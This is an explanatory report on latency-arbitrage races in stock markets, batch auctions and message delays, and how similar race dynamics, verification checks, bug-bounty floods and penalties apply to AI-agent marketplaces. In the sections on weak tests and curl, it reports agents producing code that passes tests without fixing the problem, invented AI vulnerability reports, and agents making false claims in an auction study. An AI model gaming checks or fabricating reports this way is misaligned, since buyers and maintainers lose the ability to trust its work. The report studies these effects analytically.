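Ordinary market records contain completed trades, new quotes and successful cancellations. They omit failed attempts to take or cancel a stale quote, so they show who won a race but not that anyone else competed. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for the 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in 2015. They could identify the losers from the exchange's replies to failed messages, such as orders that arrived after the quote was gone and cancellations that came too late.

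The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Margins were so small that in about 4% of races, random variation in the exchange's computers put the winner ahead even though its message had arrived after the loser's. About 22% of trading volume took place in races. The average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winning trade showed a loss one second later.

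Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, so on balance they took money from everyone else. The worked example's assumption of ten equally fast firms is therefore a little optimistic. A slower firm that posts a quote will lose nearly every race over it.

Race profits came to 0.53 hundredths of a percent of trading outside races, or 53 cents on a $10,000 trade. Investors' total cost of trading, measured by the spread they actually paid, was just over 3 hundredths of a percent. From this, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide.

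The count of races is almost a direct observation, but it depends on how close together two messages must be to belong to the same race. When messages up to three milliseconds apart could count as one race, races made up 44% of FTSE 100 volume. The 17% and $5 billion figures also require assuming that quoting firms would pass their savings on to investors and that London in 2015 resembles other markets. All these figures measure the cost of racing and don't show whether it makes prices more or less accurate.

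### How a frequent batch auction works

Budish, Cramton and Shim's remedy is to stop treating time as continuous. Each frequent batch auction lasts a short interval, for example a tenth of a second, and has four steps:

1. **Collect.** During the interval, traders submit, change and cancel orders that rivals cannot see.
2. **Clear.** When the interval ends, the exchange ranks the buy orders from the highest price down and the sell orders from the lowest price up, and finds the price at which supply meets demand.
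3. **Trade.** Everyone who trades does so at that one price. If there are too few shares to go round at that price, orders left over from earlier intervals go first, and chance decides among orders from the same interval.
4. **Publish.** The exchange announces the result and carries unfilled orders into the next auction.

Now suppose the news that raises the share's value to $100.10 comes 30 milliseconds into a 100-millisecond interval. The quoting firm has 70 milliseconds to cancel its quote, which is ample time for a computer, so the nine buyers find nothing to buy.

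If the firm's system fails and the offer at $100.00 stays in, the buyers still cannot win by being early. A bid of $100.05 beats one of $100.02, and a bid of $100.09 beats both. Competition pushes the clearing price close to $100.10. Everyone trades at that price, so the quoting firm keeps nearly all of the ten cents that used to go to the fastest buyer.

Being fast still helps when news comes just before the auction closes. If buyers can react a tenth of a millisecond sooner than the quoting firm, then for that long in each interval, or one-thousandth of the time, they can submit an order before the firm can withdraw its offer. Even then, any two fast buyers would have to outbid each other.

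### A laboratory test

For *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, Aldrich and López Vargas (2019) built a small market on this model in which people made the decisions. Twelve sessions, each with twelve participants, produced 24 separate markets of six traders. At any moment, a trader could post quotes, try to trade on others' stale quotes (sniping), or stay out, and programs carried out the choice. Traders could also pay to cut their delay from 0.5 seconds to 0.1. Half the markets used continuous trading and half used an auction every three seconds.

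The three conditions differed in how often the asset's value jumped, how many ordinary investors arrived and how much speed cost.

| Condition | Rule | Posting quotes | Sniping | Paying for speed | Lowest spread | Price error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm market | Continuous | 54% | 31% | 56% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Calm market | Batch | 79% | 20% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Frequent news, few investors | Continuous | 30% | 58% | 69% | 0.68 | 0.51 |
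| Frequent news, few investors | Batch | 79% | 14% | 31% | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Frequent news, more investors, costlier speed | Continuous | 40% | 50% | 69% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Frequent news, more investors, costlier speed | Batch | 73% | 14% | 21% | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The last column is the typical distance between a trade's price and the asset's true value, which the experimenters had set. Batch auctions, which wait to process orders together, reduced this error by 17% to 39%. This is the only result here that bears directly on accuracy.

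A sizeable minority sniped and bought speed under batch auctions, though in theory nobody should have. The test also favored the theory, because Aldrich and López Vargas took the environment from it, as they acknowledge, and a real market has features that the theory leaves out. The experiment shows that people who can choose between racing and quoting respond to the rule, most of all when news is frequent.

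### Taiwan's move to continuous trading

Real exchanges have rarely switched between the two designs. The Taiwan Stock Exchange did on March 23, 2020, when it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Before the switch, it was the only major market running such auctions all day, according to Taipei Times (2020), and it expected the change to make trading more efficient.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares Taiwan's 100 largest stocks with similar Korean ones before and after Taiwan switched to continuous trading. After the switch, traders who posted quotes lost 36.4% more to those who accepted a quote just before the price moved. If racing caused the whole increase, it accounts for about 27% of such losses under continuous trading, not far from the 31% that Aquilina and colleagues attribute to races in London.

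Investors did not bear all of it, because the rest of the spread, which covers quoting firms' other costs and their profit, fell by 10.9%, possibly because firms can sell unwanted shares at once instead of waiting for the next auction. On balance, the spread investors actually paid rose by 5.1%. The two effects cancelled out for less heavily traded stocks, so batching seems to be most valuable where trading is busiest.

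The accuracy of prices hardly changed. Indriawan and colleagues checked whether earlier price movements predicted later ones and how long prices took to reflect market-wide news. Some measures improved, some got worse and others stayed the same. The races that came with continuous trading cost investors money without clearly making prices more accurate.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same event, reporting that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and that spreads fell. According to The TRADE, the firm also found better price discovery. Indriawan and colleagues counted only the shares available at the best price and found slightly fewer of them, so the two studies may have measured different things. The academic study deserves more weight because Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with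 an interest in continuous markets. But the switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, which weakens the academic study too. The Korean comparison and the decision to leave out the months around March reduce this problem but don't remove it.

The switch is also weak evidence about auctions held every tenth of a second, because Taiwan's interval was fifty times as long. The length of the interval seems to matter. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that market quality improved overall when the same exchange had earlier shortened its interval in steps from 25 seconds to 5, between 2010 and 2014. The two studies are consistent with a best interval above zero and below 25 seconds, though they used different measures in different years.

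### Delays, and auctions for a place in line

A simpler remedy is to keep continuous trading but delay some messages. In the worked example, delaying the nine buy orders by a few milliseconds, but not the cancellation, would always let the quoting firm cancel its quote before anyone could trade on it. Arrival order would still matter, because buyers would race one another for any quote whose owner had not reacted.

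The German derivatives exchange Eurex introduced such a delay in 2019, holding orders for three milliseconds if they would trigger a trade in French share options. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, reports that quoted spreads fell by 15.9% and trading volume by 5.1%, but the spread traders actually paid fell by only 0.6%.

The detailed results make the cause uncertain as well. For options that also traded on the rival exchange Euronext, spreads fell by 8.5% on Eurex and by 7.2% on Euronext, which had no delay. For options that traded only on Eurex, fast traders became less active but spreads did not change. If protection from sniping were the main cause, spreads on those options should have fallen too. Le Moign suggests that fast traders moved to Euronext and increased competition there. That is possible, but something else may also have affected the options that both exchanges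 listed.

Other exchanges have delayed messages in different ways, with different results. Le Moign's review cites Hu (2019), who found that spreads fell by about 3% after the US exchange IEX introduced a delay that applied to everyone. It also cites Chen and colleagues (2017), who found that spreads widened on Canada's TSX Alpha, which imposed a random delay of one to three milliseconds but let traders pay to avoid it. TSX Alpha was therefore selling speed while claiming to slow the market down. A model by Khapko and Zoican (2021) helps explain why the design of the delay matters. In it, delaying every message leaves spending on speed unchanged because it doesn't alter who arrives first, while delaying only incoming trades reduces that spending by about 20%.

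IEX's plan for an options exchange led to a lawsuit over a 350-microsecond delay, according to Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel’s Petition Against IEX Options* (2026). Citadel Securities' lawyer argued that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The argument has some merit, since a delay that protects quoting firms does favour them over the traders who accept their quotes. In May a federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the regulator's approval, finding substantial evidence that latency arbitrage harms the options market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026). The ruling allows the exchange to use the delay but does not establish how well it will work. OCC (2026), a clearing house,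 announced in October that it would settle the new exchange's trades.

Blockchains show that grouping orders is not enough on its own. They process transactions in batches called blocks, but the transactions within a block usually take effect one after another, and whoever assembles the block has some choice over the order, so traders can pay for an early place. If the ten firms in the worked example were bidding for first place, the nine buyers would each offer up to nearly 10 cents to trade, and the quoting firm would offer up to the same amount to cancel. The quoting firm loses about 10 cents whether or not it wins the place, and that money goes to whoever sells the place.

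Auctioning trading order can thus replace some spending on faster equipment with auction payments, but investors still face wider spreads. A frequent batch auction lets the quoting firm keep the money because all trades in a batch happen at the same time and price. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) cites front-running on blockchains as another example of an ordering rule that creates the behaviour people complain about. In front-running, a trader sees someone else's pending transaction and gets ahead of it.

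### Why exchanges keep the race

Few exchanges have offered batch auctions, even though doing so might attract investors if batching saves them money. Indriawan and colleagues noted in 2021 that only one US operator, Cboe, had permission to run batch auctions, on one of its smaller exchanges and alongside continuous trading.

An exchange that ended the race would earn less, whether its revenue depends more on trading volume or on sales of data and fast connections. Trading volume rose in Taiwan after the switch, probably because sniping generates trades, and Indriawan and colleagues point out that exchange revenue depends on volume. In a talk hosted by a16z crypto, Eric Budish said exchanges make more money from selling data and fast connections than from trading fees.

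Marketplaces for AI agents could develop the same interest. An operator that takes a fee on each completed job gains from quick matches, and it could sell earlier notice of new requests to some sellers' agents. Buyers would then pay for the race through higher quotes, much as investors do. An operator that competes for buyers has a reason to resist this if buyers can tell that its sellers are hurrying.

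### Collection windows for agents

Even if a marketplace doesn't change its rules, a buyer's agent can run something like a batch auction by combining three measures that each address a different problem.

**A collection window** lets slower offers arrive before the buyer chooses. In the dishwasher example, where quotes came after 2, 15 and 40 seconds, a 45-second window would have included the correct $60 quote, while a 20-second window would have included only the two quotes for unnecessary pumps. The buyer should announce the window when it sends the request, so that sellers don't rush unnecessarily.

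**Sealed offers** stay hidden until the window closes. If sellers can see one another's offers, a fast agent can wait for a careful rival's diagnosis, copy it and undercut the price by a dollar. Hiding the offers from the buying agent too stops it from paying for the first one before the others arrive, and keeps an early price from influencing how it judges later ones.

**Random order of presentation** matters because the buying agent still has to read the offers in some order. If it reads them in order of arrival and prefers whatever is at the top, sellers still gain by responding first within the window. Shuffling the offers removes that advantage but doesn't improve the agent's judgment. An agent that always picks the top offer would choose each of three shuffled sellers a third of the time, whatever they proposed, so sellers would have no reason to do good work. Asking the agent to choose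 several times, reshuffling each time, would expose the problem because its choice would keep changing.

A stock exchange can settle a batch of orders by price alone because shares in a company are all alike. Repair quotes vary in quality, so collecting them over a window replaces the race with competition on price and quality only to the extent that the buyer can judge quality. A buyer that cannot tell whether a confident diagnosis is correct will pick the cheapest quote.

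Magentic Marketplace gives windows some indirect support, since several models with first-proposal bias chose evenly when they saw the options together. Fradkin and Krishnan gave bidders 90 seconds in their software auction, but they compared it with a fixed choice of model rather than a first-come version, so their results don't isolate the window's effect. The missing experiment would send the same set of unequal offers one at a time to half the buying agents and all together to the rest, then count how often each group picks the best.

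### How long to wait

A longer window gives sellers more time to work and lets more of them reply, but it also delays the answer. The accuracy curve from the repair example shows how this trade-off depends on urgency. The table gives the answer's value to the buyer as a share of the value of an immediate correct answer. That value decays by about 1% a second for an ordinary repair and about 10% a second for a flooded kitchen.

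| Answer arrives after | Accuracy | Value, ordinary repair | Value, flooded kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 seconds | 67% | 64% | 44% |
| 10 seconds | 82% | 74% | 30% |
| 17 seconds | 91% | 77% | 17% |
| 30 seconds | 98% | 72% | 5% |
| 60 seconds | almost 100% | 55% | under 1% |

In the earlier example of an ordinary repair, racing agents answered after 4 seconds, which gave the buyer 64%. A 17-second window raises this to 77%, but a window of more than about 44 seconds leaves the buyer worse off than the race did, even though the answer is nearly certain to be right. For the flooded kitchen, any window does harm. A marketplace that imposed one window on every request would therefore hurt some customers, so it would do better to let each buyer set the length.

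These figures assume that agents use all the time available and that the buyer receives a single answer. Agents that pay for their own computing might stop sooner. However, a window usually brings in several offers, and the buyer gains a good deal from comparing the first few.

Sellers can still end up racing because of how the window opens or closes. If a buyer closes it after three offers because a fourth would add little, sellers race to be among the first three. A buyer might instead close it at a random moment to stop everyone from replying at the last second, but this has the same effect on a seller as rivals do in the stopping rule. If the window has a 5% chance of closing each second, λ is 5% a second, and the agent deliberates less as a result. The marketplace Claw Earn has a milder version of this problem because its window opens when the first agent shows interest, so a hasty agent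 starts the countdown for everyone else.

When an online auction has a fixed, announced deadline and bidders can see the current price, they often wait until the final seconds so that nobody has time to respond. Sealed offers remove that motive. An agent may still reply at the last moment because it has been working until then, which is what the buyer wanted. A network delay could still push a good offer past the deadline, but a short grace period for messages sent on time would deal with most such cases.

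First-come rules are still appropriate where agents wait for work instead of competing to answer. Che (2026), in *Dynamic Market Design*, surveys models of queues that serve people in order of arrival, in reverse order or at random. Serving them in order of arrival is best when the operator also controls who may join and what those waiting know about the queue. A marketplace with many similar jobs could likewise give each one to the agent that has been idle longest. That agent would have the job to itself and could take its time, though it might still hurry to rejoin the queue.

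Che also notes that waiting uses up people's time without giving anything to anyone else, whereas a payment goes to someone. Choosing an agent at random can therefore be better than using waiting times to find out which one wants a job most.

### Market rules as a layer of alignment

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what people want, and most work on it concerns the system itself. Inverso and colleagues argue that in a market it also depends on the rules under which agents meet. These rules, which they call the market core, determine how orders enter, which have priority, how they match and what remains afterwards. If the core rewards speed or manipulation, agents that learn from experience may learn to race or manipulate, so training each agent to behave well may not be enough.

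In the ten-firm example, no firm lies or breaks a rule, and each does what its owner would want. Investors still pay for the race, and a firm that declined to buy speed would lose money without ending it. The laboratory markets suggest that changing the rule works where appealing to the firms would not.

Inverso and colleagues also want operators to write market rules in a formal language so that operators can prove properties of those rules, but they acknowledge limits to this approach. One could prove that a matching program never breaks its own priority rules, or that it leaves no possible trade undone. Sniping is harder to rule out because it also depends on how agents respond to the program. Spreads and price stability depend even more on agents' behaviour.

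This is a short workshop position paper with no experiments or proofs. Its evidence that rules create races comes from Budish, Aquilina and their colleagues, who studied conventional trading firms. The paper presents its claim that AI agents would learn to exploit a bad rule as an expectation, and it is a reasonable one. It also acknowledges that batch auctions arguably make price formation somewhat less continuous.

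Good rules do not necessarily make agents trustworthy. In *Evolving Deception*, bidders made false claims in most sessions even though arrival order did not count. Even if a marketplace proved that its software ignores arrival order within a window, a dishonest agent could spend the whole window making its proposal more persuasive.

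## Checking answers before paying

An agent gains little from a persuasive proposal if the buyer pays only for finished work that passes a check. The checker might be a test suite, a proof checker, an expert or another language model. If agents are also racing, the prize goes to the first answer that passes, which is called a first-to-pass rule. A wrong answer no longer ends the race, because the buyer can reject it and wait for the next one. This partly protects the buyer from rushed answers, but someone still has to check them.

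### How good the accepted answers are

Suppose a fraction q of the submitted answers is right. The checker passes every right answer, and it passes wrong ones at rate f, its false-accept rate. If q is 0.5 and f is 0.1, then out of 100 submissions the checker passes 50 right answers and 5 wrong ones. In general, the share of accepted answers that are right is

q / (q + (1 − q)f),

and each accepted answer takes an average of 1/(q + (1 − q)f) checks. With f = 0.1, the results are as follows.

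| Right among submitted answers | Right among accepted answers | Checks per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 91% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 71% | 3.6 |

When the share of correct submissions falls from 90% to 50%, the buyer hardly notices, but the checker's work rises by about two thirds. At 20%, the buyer also gets noticeably more wrong answers. Rejecting right answers also does harm. If the checker passed only half of them, the 91% in the middle row would drop to 83%, and each accepted answer would take 3.3 checks.

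Collecting more submissions doesn't solve the problem. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) shows that the chance of getting a right answer after N submissions is the share of accepted answers that are right, given above, multiplied by the chance that at least one submission passes. With q = 0.2 and f = 0.1, that is 45% after three submissions and 69% after ten, and it never exceeds 71%. The derivation assumes that arrival order is unrelated to quality. If hasty agents answer first and are wrong more often, the first answer to pass will be less likely to be right than these figures suggest.

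The formula also assumes that submissions are independent and equally likely to be right, but real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% of submissions right, and half are hard, with 10% right. Overall q is 0.5, for which the formula gives 91% accuracy. But if the buyer keeps every task open until something passes, accepted answers are right 99% of the time on easy tasks and 53% on hard ones, for an average of 76%. A buyer therefore has more reason to doubt an answer that passed after many others failed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that the more attempts language models needed at a problem before one passed, the more often the accepted answer was false.

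### Why free retries encourage haste

Under the stopping rule, an agent with one submission can work longer if the buyer rejects wrong answers. Allowing retries without penalty can instead lead it to work for less time. In the repair example with one rival, who submits a right answer at a rate of 0.1 per ten seconds, suppose that every attempt needs an extra ten seconds of set-up, the check is perfect and immediate, and an agent that fails can start again with the same chance of success.

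| Strategy | Accuracy of each answer | Chance of payment, one submission | Chance of payment, unlimited submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right after set-up | 50% | 45% | 83% |
| Work for 17 more seconds | 91% | 69% | 75% |

The careful strategy is better if an agent can submit only one answer, but guessing is better if submissions are unlimited, because a wrong guess sets the agent back only ten seconds. The buyer also benefits, since guessing produces a right answer every 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for careful work. However, the checker has more work, handling 2 answers for every right one instead of 1.1.

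Guessing is less attractive when an agent that fails once is likely to fail again. In Iyengar's example, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems however often it tries.

### Several agents on one task

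A buyer can also give the same task to two agents and take whichever answer passes. *MarketBench* gives the chance that at least one succeeds as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

provided that their successes are independent. For the earlier pair of agents, a cheap one that can do 60% of tasks and a strong one that can do 90%, this is 96%. The extra six percentage points are worth more than the cheap agent costs, so running both is better than running the strong agent alone.

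If the buyer can wait, running the agents one after the other is better still. The buyer tries the cheap agent first and pays for the strong one only in the 40% of cases where the first answer fails the check. The chance of success is still 96%, but the average cost drops from $1.10 to $0.50. The average yield is $4.30 per task, compared with $3.70 in parallel, and close to the $4.38 possible if both agents knew in advance which tasks they could do. A reliable check can thus largely make up for current agents' lack of this knowledge. Parallel attempts are worth the extra money when waiting for a second attempt would be expensive, as in the flooded kitchen.

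In a race, the losing agents pay for the duplicated work. If ten agents each spend $0.50 competing for a $4 prize and all have the same chance of winning, each earns $0.40 on average, for an average loss of $0.10. Some will leave, and others will spend less on each answer.

Here too, assuming that agents succeed independently overstates the benefit of adding more of them. On 50 of *MarketBench*'s software tasks, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37, and at least one of the six models solved 42, leaving eight unsolved. If their successes had been independent, almost every task would have been solved, even if the other five models had each solved only half of them. Extra agents add most when they have different strengths, and a second copy of the same model may add very little.

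### Which answers a buyer can check

The false-accept rate is lowest for formal proofs. A proof checker verifies every step, so the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express what the buyer meant. Software tests are weaker because they try a program on only some inputs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that tests can pass wrong programs when a model makes many attempts.

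Programs that compare an answer with a stored solution mostly err by rejecting right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of these programs, reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers they accept are right. But they reject 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions, often because of notation or wording. These programs are useful for training and testing models, but they can't help a buyer who doesn't already know the answer.

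Advice, research and forecasts are usually hard to check before paying. A buyer can't check a forecast until the event happens, or a diagnosis until the repair is made. The buyer could ask another language model to judge the answer, but such judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on one mathematics test were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Given enough submissions, a majority vote can even lower the accuracy of accepted answers. This happens if the vote raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Iyengar's judges met that condition on the mathematics test but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

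### Passing a weak test

Even a respected test can accept wrong answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites evidence that agents could pass 7.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench, the collection of software tasks from which *MarketBench* drew, without fixing the problem. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used stronger tests on a related set of 500 tasks and rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 program changes that had passed the original tests.

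Yu and colleagues found gaps in the tests for programming tasks by having a language model write plausible but wrong solutions, then added tests that rejected them. They strengthened the tests for half the tasks. In one task, a program had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so they accepted 25 changes that left out the conversion.

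Their figures also allow a rough estimate of f, the false-accept rate. Thirty agents attempted 500 tasks each, which makes 15,000 attempts. If the stronger tests are right, 8,857 attempts succeeded and 6,143 failed. The original tests passed 2,184 of the failures, or about 36%. At that rate, if a fifth of submissions were correct, only 41% of accepted answers would be correct.

The rate may change once agents compete. An agent earns as much for a wrong answer that passes as for a right one, and the wrong one may take less time. Suppose a proper fix takes twenty minutes and code written to suit the tests takes five, and both pass equally often. Agents that write to the tests will win most races, and owners will copy them. This doesn't require any agent to intend to deceive, since one that quits as soon as the tests pass will produce the same kind of code.

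*SWE-ABS* shows that the opportunity exists, but not that the leading agents got ahead by using it. The top four agents' scores fell by an average of 14.3 percentage points under the stronger tests, almost the same as the 14.6-point average for all thirty. The weak tests still ranked the wrong agent first. Under the stronger tests, its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and it dropped to fifth place.

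Hiding the tests makes it harder for agents to write code just to pass them. But an agent can learn something about a hidden test from every rejection, so unlimited retries gradually reveal it. Limiting submissions therefore helps keep the tests hidden, as well as protecting the checker.

### What happened at curl

Bug bounties apply a first-to-pass rule to real work. They pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and usually only the first person to report each flaw is paid. Google's *Duplicates*, a page of advice for people who report flaws, mentions some who were beaten by days, hours, minutes and, once, seconds.

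The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have published unusually detailed accounts of how they check vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described a team of seven that received three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took from a few hours to several days and usually involved more than one person. Many reports that year were worthless. One, included in Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), described a crash in a function that doesn't exist.

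On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying for security reports. It also moved them from HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports, to GitHub, but returned to HackerOne in March because the move had been a mistake. *curl security moves again* (2026) confirmed that curl still did not pay rewards.

The reports kept coming, and in April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the volume at about double the 2025 rate. But they were now much better, and 15% to 16% of them identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. By October, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), invented reports had practically disappeared since spring, although every recent report had involved AI. Stenberg's weekly note of October 24 counted about ten new reports a day over several days, roughly twenty times the rate a year earlier.

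A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report that cites a made-up function, but higher-quality reports take longer to assess, according to Stenberg's slides. The formula for checks per accepted answer leaves out this difference because it counts every check equally, however long it takes.

### Racing or cheap submissions

The curl case shows that reports can flood in without a cash prize. They increased after the prizes ended, most likely because AI had made them so easy to produce. Reporters may still have competed for public credit, so the race may not have ended entirely.

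It is harder to tell whether ending payments improved the reports, because the AI tools improved at about the same time. Google's experience suggests that payments may attract bad reports. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on October 1, 2026, and said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Curl, which paid nothing, was receiving mostly accurate reports by then.

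But whether a report counts as "invalid" depends on the standard used. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts: five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. So 91% of the reports identified real problems, but only 11% identified vulnerabilities. A bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities would reject the 36 reports of ordinary bugs.

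The scanner had no competitors and earned no reward, so racing can't explain why it reported so many bugs as vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently raised its standard for minor vulnerabilities, which is part of why the figure was as low as 11%.

Racing is more clearly linked to duplicate reports. In *Documentation*, a proposed addition to the Linux kernel's security guidance, Willy Tarreau (2026) observes that several researchers using AI tend to find the same bug at once, often on the same day. Reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. Most of the reports were correct, but the duplicates overwhelmed the people sorting them.

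These accounts are good evidence that low-effort submissions can overwhelm checkers. They are weak evidence that racing makes a given report worse, because none of them compares rushed reports with unrushed ones.

### Rules that protect the checker

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave up a strict first-reporter rule in 2020 because losing by a few hours frustrated researchers. Its *Security Bug Bounty Program* now splits the payment when outsiders report the same flaw within 48 hours, and pays extra for the better report. This works much like a second prize in the stopping rule. If AI users often find a bug on the same day, many of their reports will arrive within the 48 hours.

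Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* encourages researchers to report flaws as early as possible, since attackers may find the same ones. It sets the payment after the researcher has discussed the flaw with developers, so a researcher can report first and improve the test case later without losing money. However, a first report that is too vague to act on can lose its priority. Mozilla gives no figures on whether these rules improved the reports.

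Other programmes have reduced what they accept or pay for. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for open-source projects, paused accepting new reports, according to SecurityWeek. The software project Node.js lost that funding and stopped paying for reports, but still accepts them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme, as Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Google, however, paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to SecurityWeek.

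Since October 26, curl has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public so that anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. The project also limits each contributor to two open code proposals at a time. As in the repair example, people who can make only a few submissions have more reason to make each one good. Deposits and submission fees could have a similar effect.

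A programme can also ask for evidence that a machine can check. Mozilla requires a test case that reproduces the flaw, and the kernel's guidance is to submit one that the reporter has verified. Such a rule would have filtered out the invented crashes of 2025. It is less effective against the current flood of reports, because AI tools now produce good test cases easily. A test case can show that a program misbehaves, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the fault puts anyone at risk.

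## Penalties, deposits and pay for quality

If a buyer does nothing more than reject wrong answers, an agent that guesses wrong loses only the work it put into the guess, so guessing can still be the most profitable strategy. A buyer can make guessing less attractive by charging for wrong answers, holding a deposit, or paying more for better work.

### A penalty that puts a floor under accuracy

Suppose the first agent to answer ends the race. It receives the payment if it is right and pays L times that amount if it is wrong, so L = 3 means a $30 charge on a $10 job. As a share of the payment, its expected earnings from stopping at time t are

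e^(−λt) [q(t) − L(1 − q(t))].

With the accuracy curve from the repair example and L of at least 1, earnings are highest when the agent stops at an accuracy of

1 − λ / ((1 + L)(1 + λ)).

| Penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 67% | 50% | 50% | none |
| L = 1 | 95% | 83% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| L = 3 | 98% | 92% | 87.5% | 77% | 75% |
| L = 9 | 99% | 97% | 95% | 91% | 90% |

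At λ = 1, an agent that faces no penalty answers at once and is right half the time. With a penalty of L = 3, it works for 14 seconds before answering and is right 87.5% of the time.

Accuracy never falls below L/(1 + L), however many rivals there are, because answering below that level loses money on average. If the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the pay for a right one (L = 3), an agent that is right 70% of the time can expect to gain $7 and lose $9 on a $10 job, so it does better not to answer.

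The floor matters most when two agents know they started together, because without a penalty both would guess immediately. With L = 3, neither will answer before reaching about 75% accuracy, after seven seconds, since winning any earlier would cost it money.

L should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right diagnosis is worth $60 to the buyer and a wrong one wastes $180 on a pump, the buyer should want an answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. L = 3 gives the agent the same threshold. In the flooded kitchen, a penalty does harm if a wrong answer wastes only time. An 87.5% accurate answer after 14 seconds is worth 22% of an immediate correct one, while an immediate guess is worth 50%.

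### Whether language models respond to penalties

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same threshold for testing language models. The test would tell a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, and give no points for "I don't know". At a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points.

Current models may ignore penalties for wrong answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties of up to 100 times the reward on models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The models almost never declined to answer, even on very hard questions where a high penalty made declining the better choice. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide made little difference.

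Applying the threshold for the models, based on their stated confidence, reduced every model's losses on the hardest test. They all still lost points on average, presumably because they were overconfident. An agent's owner could apply the threshold in ordinary code instead of relying on the model to weigh the penalty.

Training can also help by teaching a model to adjust to a required accuracy. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model on questions that stated a required accuracy, with penalties to match. As the requirement rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% required.

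An earlier attempt failed, partly because of a common training method, according to He and colleagues. The method rescales rewards within each group of answers to a question. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, rescaling gives a wrong answer the same weight whatever its penalty. Developers who use this method to train agents on market earnings could cancel out a penalty without noticing.

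### How deposits enforce a penalty, and where they fail

A penalty works only if the buyer can collect it. An agent with an empty account can take the payment when it is right and disappear when it is wrong. With a forfeitable deposit, the agent hands over money before it starts, and a third party or a program returns it only if the answer passes a check. The penalty then cannot exceed the deposit. An agent that deposits $1 for a $10 job faces L = 0.1, even if the rules set a higher penalty.

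On ClawTasks, a marketplace with a mode in which the first agent to claim a task gets it, the agent staked 10% of the bounty, according to BestHub's *Clawdbot Evolves*. It lost the stake if the buyer rejected the work or time ran out. Leaving aside the cost of the work, a stake of this size discourages only claims with less than a 9% chance of success. ClawTasks offers little evidence on how well its stakes worked, because by February 7, 2026 it had only unpaid tasks, according to StartClaw's *ClawTasks quick start* (2026).

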